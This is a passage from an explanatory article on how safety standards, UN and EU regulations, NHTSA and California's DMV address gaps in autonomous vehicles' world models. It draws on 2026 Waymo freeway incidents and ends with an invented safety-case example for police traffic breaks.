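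Theodoridis and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which a vision-language model makes high-level decisions and a specialised driving module computes the path. The module's input format limits which decisions the model can pass on. If the only options are "continue", "slow down" and "stop", the model can pass on an officer's signal to wait, but not an instruction to use the oncoming lane.

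A company could also run an end-to-end network alongside a planner that uses an object list. The planner could reject any path that would hit a listed object, including one the network had missed. If the planner's schema could not represent an officer's instruction, the network might still detect the officer, but this would help only if its command to stop could override the planner's command to go.

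Letting either system stop the car would cover more omissions but cause more needless stops. If each system missed one concrete block in 100 and their failures were independent, both would miss the same block only once in 10,000. The failures probably wouldn't be independent, because a company would likely train both systems on the same recordings. If one system also missed half of the blocks that the other missed, the car would hit one in 200.

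## What do safety standards and regulators require?

Whether a company writes a schema or trains a network, it has to persuade an assessor or regulator that the vehicle is safe. Most of the main standards and laws require an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and none requires proof that the vehicle's world model is complete. They differ in how directly the argument has to address omissions from the model.

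### ISO 21448 and hazards without a failure

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, mainly addresses faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when every component works as designed. These include hazards caused by omissions from the vehicle's world model, such as a schema that lacks a towing relation.

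The standard traces such a hazard to a "functional insufficiency", a weakness in the system's specification or performance that leads to dangerous behaviour when a triggering condition occurs on the road. Suppose a vehicle's schema can't represent a traffic break by a weaving patrol car. The missing relation is an insufficiency of specification, the weaving patrol car is the triggering condition, and the dangerous behaviour is overtaking it. If the schema had the relation but the software detected it only half the time, the insufficiency would be one of performance.

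ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An empty road by day | Low sun that hides a traffic light |
| Unknown | An unfamiliar vehicle that the software handles well by luck | A traffic break that nobody at the company has thought of |

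The developer has to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. For known ones, the developer changes the design or restricts where the vehicle drives, then tests the result. To find unknown ones, the developer runs varied road tests and simulations until the estimated risk falls below a limit chosen beforehand. If the limit were one dangerous event per million hours, about three million hours without such an event would be enough for 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit.

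This statistical argument can cover omissions that nobody has identified, because a collision counts against the vehicle whatever its cause. But it only covers events that somebody recognises. A vehicle that drives through an empty closed lane hits nothing, and if its software can't represent the closure, it won't log an error.

ISO 21448 doesn't require a developer to justify the list of properties and relations in the world model. Its closest requirements are to look for insufficient specifications and the conditions that trigger them, and to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptably low.

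### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, comes closer. Koopman led the drafting. The standard covers vehicles and other machines that operate without human supervision, and requires a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

UL 4600 requires the developer to argue that the "perception ontology", the set of objects and events that perception is designed to recognise, covers the operational design domain acceptably. A company whose ontology omits horse riders would have to add them, show that they don't occur where its vehicles drive, or explain how a vehicle stays safe around something that fits no category.

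The developer proposes what "acceptably" means, and an independent assessor examines the argument. The requirement is clearer for objects and events than for relations. A company could list patrol cars, cones and lanes and still have no way to record that a patrol car is closing a lane. UL 4600 partly compensates with long lists of prompts, made up of hazards and past mistakes that the safety case has to address or justify leaving out, so a developer can benefit from what others have overlooked.

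ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to machine learning in road vehicles, so it also covers networks that have no schema. A developer describes the inputs a learned component will encounter, derives requirements for the training and test data, and argues that the remaining errors are acceptable. The requirement most relevant to missing relations is that the data adequately represent those inputs. A data set with ten police officers in 100,000 clips could fail this requirement, but only if the developer's description mentions officers directing traffic. The document doesn't require a separate test for every relation that a network might discard during training.

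Each of the three documents is voluntary unless a regulator adopts it. Newer guidance may not apply to existing fleets. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* covers design, testing and monitoring after deployment, but exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it came out.

### The UN regulations and the EU rules

The UN forum for vehicle regulations approved two closely related texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale.

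UN Regulation No. 185 was still legally a draft in autumn 2026, although news reports described the rules as adopted. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect after that, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The UN global technical regulation doesn't bind American companies directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory is expected to start its own process of adopting some or all of the text, but can decline if it gives written reasons.

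Both texts require a safety case and a safety management system (the manufacturer's procedures for finding and controlling risks). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This comparison helps with omissions because it doesn't depend on what the software can record. For example, a careful driver stays behind a weaving patrol car even if the manufacturer has never heard of a traffic break. But draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues vehicle regulations, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the comparison.

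The texts also rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark, as a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March. This approach can cover situations that no test includes, but the result depends heavily on the quality of the review. In a September paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom identified requirements in No. 185 that lack specific assessment provisions. Japan has proposed considering special requirements for end-to-end systems, partly because investigators find it hard to trace the cause of an accident inside a single network.

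The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended in March 2026. A manufacturer must document that its system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to occupants and other road users, in the relevant scenarios and throughout the system's life. The duty is broad enough to include harm from an omission, but someone still has to decide which scenarios are relevant. Designers make the same judgement when they write a schema.

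### The American approach

The United States requires no comparable approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not yet how well software drives. If a vehicle turns out to have a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer has to report and repair it. Federal law therefore doesn't generally require a company to show anything in advance about situations its model can't represent.

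NHTSA finds many defects through mandatory crash reports. According to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency received 517 reports of alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between mid-June and the end of 2025. By July 2026, its follow-up on crash reports, including those about driver assistance, had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Crash reports are a poor way to find an omission that hasn't yet led to a crash. Waymo's autumn incidents in closed freeway lanes caused no collisions, so crash reports alone would probably not have revealed them.

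In March 2026, NHTSA began work on the first federal performance requirements for automated driving. US law requires such standards to be objective, with test procedures that let manufacturers check whether their vehicles comply. Standards of this kind work well for known omissions from a vehicle's world model. For example, regulators could specify a patrol car's speed and path and require the automated vehicle to stay behind it. They could hardly write an objective test for omissions that nobody has identified, so a performance standard would need a safety case or field monitoring alongside it.

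NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with proposed chapters on safety cases, emergency responders and roadworks. It plans to accept comments on these topics until 31 July 2027.

### What regulators did in 2026

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless systems about vehicles that interfered with emergency crews. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) reported several cases of vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones.

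Morrison called this inability a "functional insufficiency", the term that ISO 21448 uses, although he didn't cite the standard. He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". If NHTSA holds to that view, a developer will find it hard to use rarity to justify a schema that can't represent such scenes.

The letter is a request, which NHTSA's accompanying press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, describes as a "call to action". In the letter, NHTSA announced meetings with developers by the end of July and said it would use its enforcement powers against those who don't address significant safety concerns. NHTSA sets no test in the letter and doesn't ask developers whether their vehicles failed to record the emergency or recorded it and responded badly.

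California went further because companies need a state permit to run driverless cars there. On 11 November, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It cited three Waymos that entered a construction zone on 5 November and another that tried to pass patrol cars during a traffic break the next day.

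The main reason was repetition, since the DMV pointed out that the November incidents came after Waymo had made corrections for similar ones in May. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both that claim and the DMV's finding could be correct, because a good average over millions of miles doesn't show that a car can handle one uncommon arrangement of police cars.

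CBS News reports that to get the ban lifted, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. These conditions concern the cars' behaviour, so Waymo could meet them by adding a relation to its model, retraining a network or changing how the planner ranks hazards, and the public might never learn which. The phrase "other roadway situations" is open-ended, so the DMV will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

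Other new rules in California limit the harm from omissions in a vehicle's world model without requiring anyone to find them. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also electronically request that a fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

### A safety argument for the traffic break

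In this invented example, a developer suspected that its model couldn't represent a traffic break, added the missing relation, and then wrote the argument below. A complete safety case would contain hundreds of such arguments.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On freeways, the vehicle stays behind a patrol car that is running a traffic break |
| Evidence from the record | The schema links the patrol car to every lane it is holding back, including lanes it isn't in |
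| Evidence from behaviour | The vehicle stays behind a weaving patrol car with flashing lights, but passes one that is parked on the shoulder with the same lights |
| Remaining doubt | Police motorcycles, two patrol cars side by side, or a lorry that hides the patrol car |
| Field monitoring | The company compares police records of traffic breaks with the positions of its vehicles and reviews the footage of every match |
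| Response | One confirmed failure suspends freeway trips |

The two behavioural tests both use flashing lights, so a vehicle that had merely learned to stay behind flashing lights would fail the second.

If the vehicle passes 300 independent tests without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the vehicle fails in fewer than 1% of traffic breaks like those in the tests. For a fleet that encounters ten traffic breaks a week, that allows up to about five failures a year. To reduce the limit to one a year, the company would need about 1,560 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real traffic breaks closely.

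Police records make the monitoring much stronger because they don't depend on the vehicle's schema. If the software had recorded a traffic break only as a slow car ahead, the company would still find the encounter by matching the times and places in the police records to the vehicle's. The police would have to share their records, and some traffic breaks may not appear in them.

General safety indicators are a weaker substitute. A European Commission paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs tested two of them, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. At distinguishing crashes from normal driving, distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Time to collision might have fallen when an officer swerved in front of the Waymo on 6 November, but neither indicator would respond to a car alone in a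 closed lane.

### Does such an argument include only the doubts its authors thought of?

However, a team that had never heard of traffic breaks wouldn't have written this argument. After Waymo's June update, for instance, a careful argument about construction zones could have covered cones, signs and ramp closures without mentioning patrol cars. A long list of answered doubts might also have made reviewers less inclined to look for others.

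Writing an argument down still lets other people correct it. For example, while the UN rules were being drafted in May 2026, an expert from the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the other experts replied that the draft already described animal behaviour elsewhere, in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. The group agreed to examine the definition further. An outsider could raise the question because the definition was available to read, whereas companies usually show their safety cases only to assessors and regulators.

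Field evidence can also test how complete the safety case's list of doubts is. Suppose reviewers examine 40 surprising events in three months and find that 12 match no doubt on the list. The list has then missed too much, and the company should widen its search for doubts and restrict its vehicles in the meantime. If only one of the 40 falls outside the list, the list deserves more trust. For this check to be meaningful, the company has to include events reported by police, passengers and other drivers, since its own software may not flag events that its model can't represent.

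The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a developer may first discover an unlisted doubt through a serious crash. The developer can reduce that risk by starting with a few vehicles at low speed and expanding only as the share of unlisted surprises falls.
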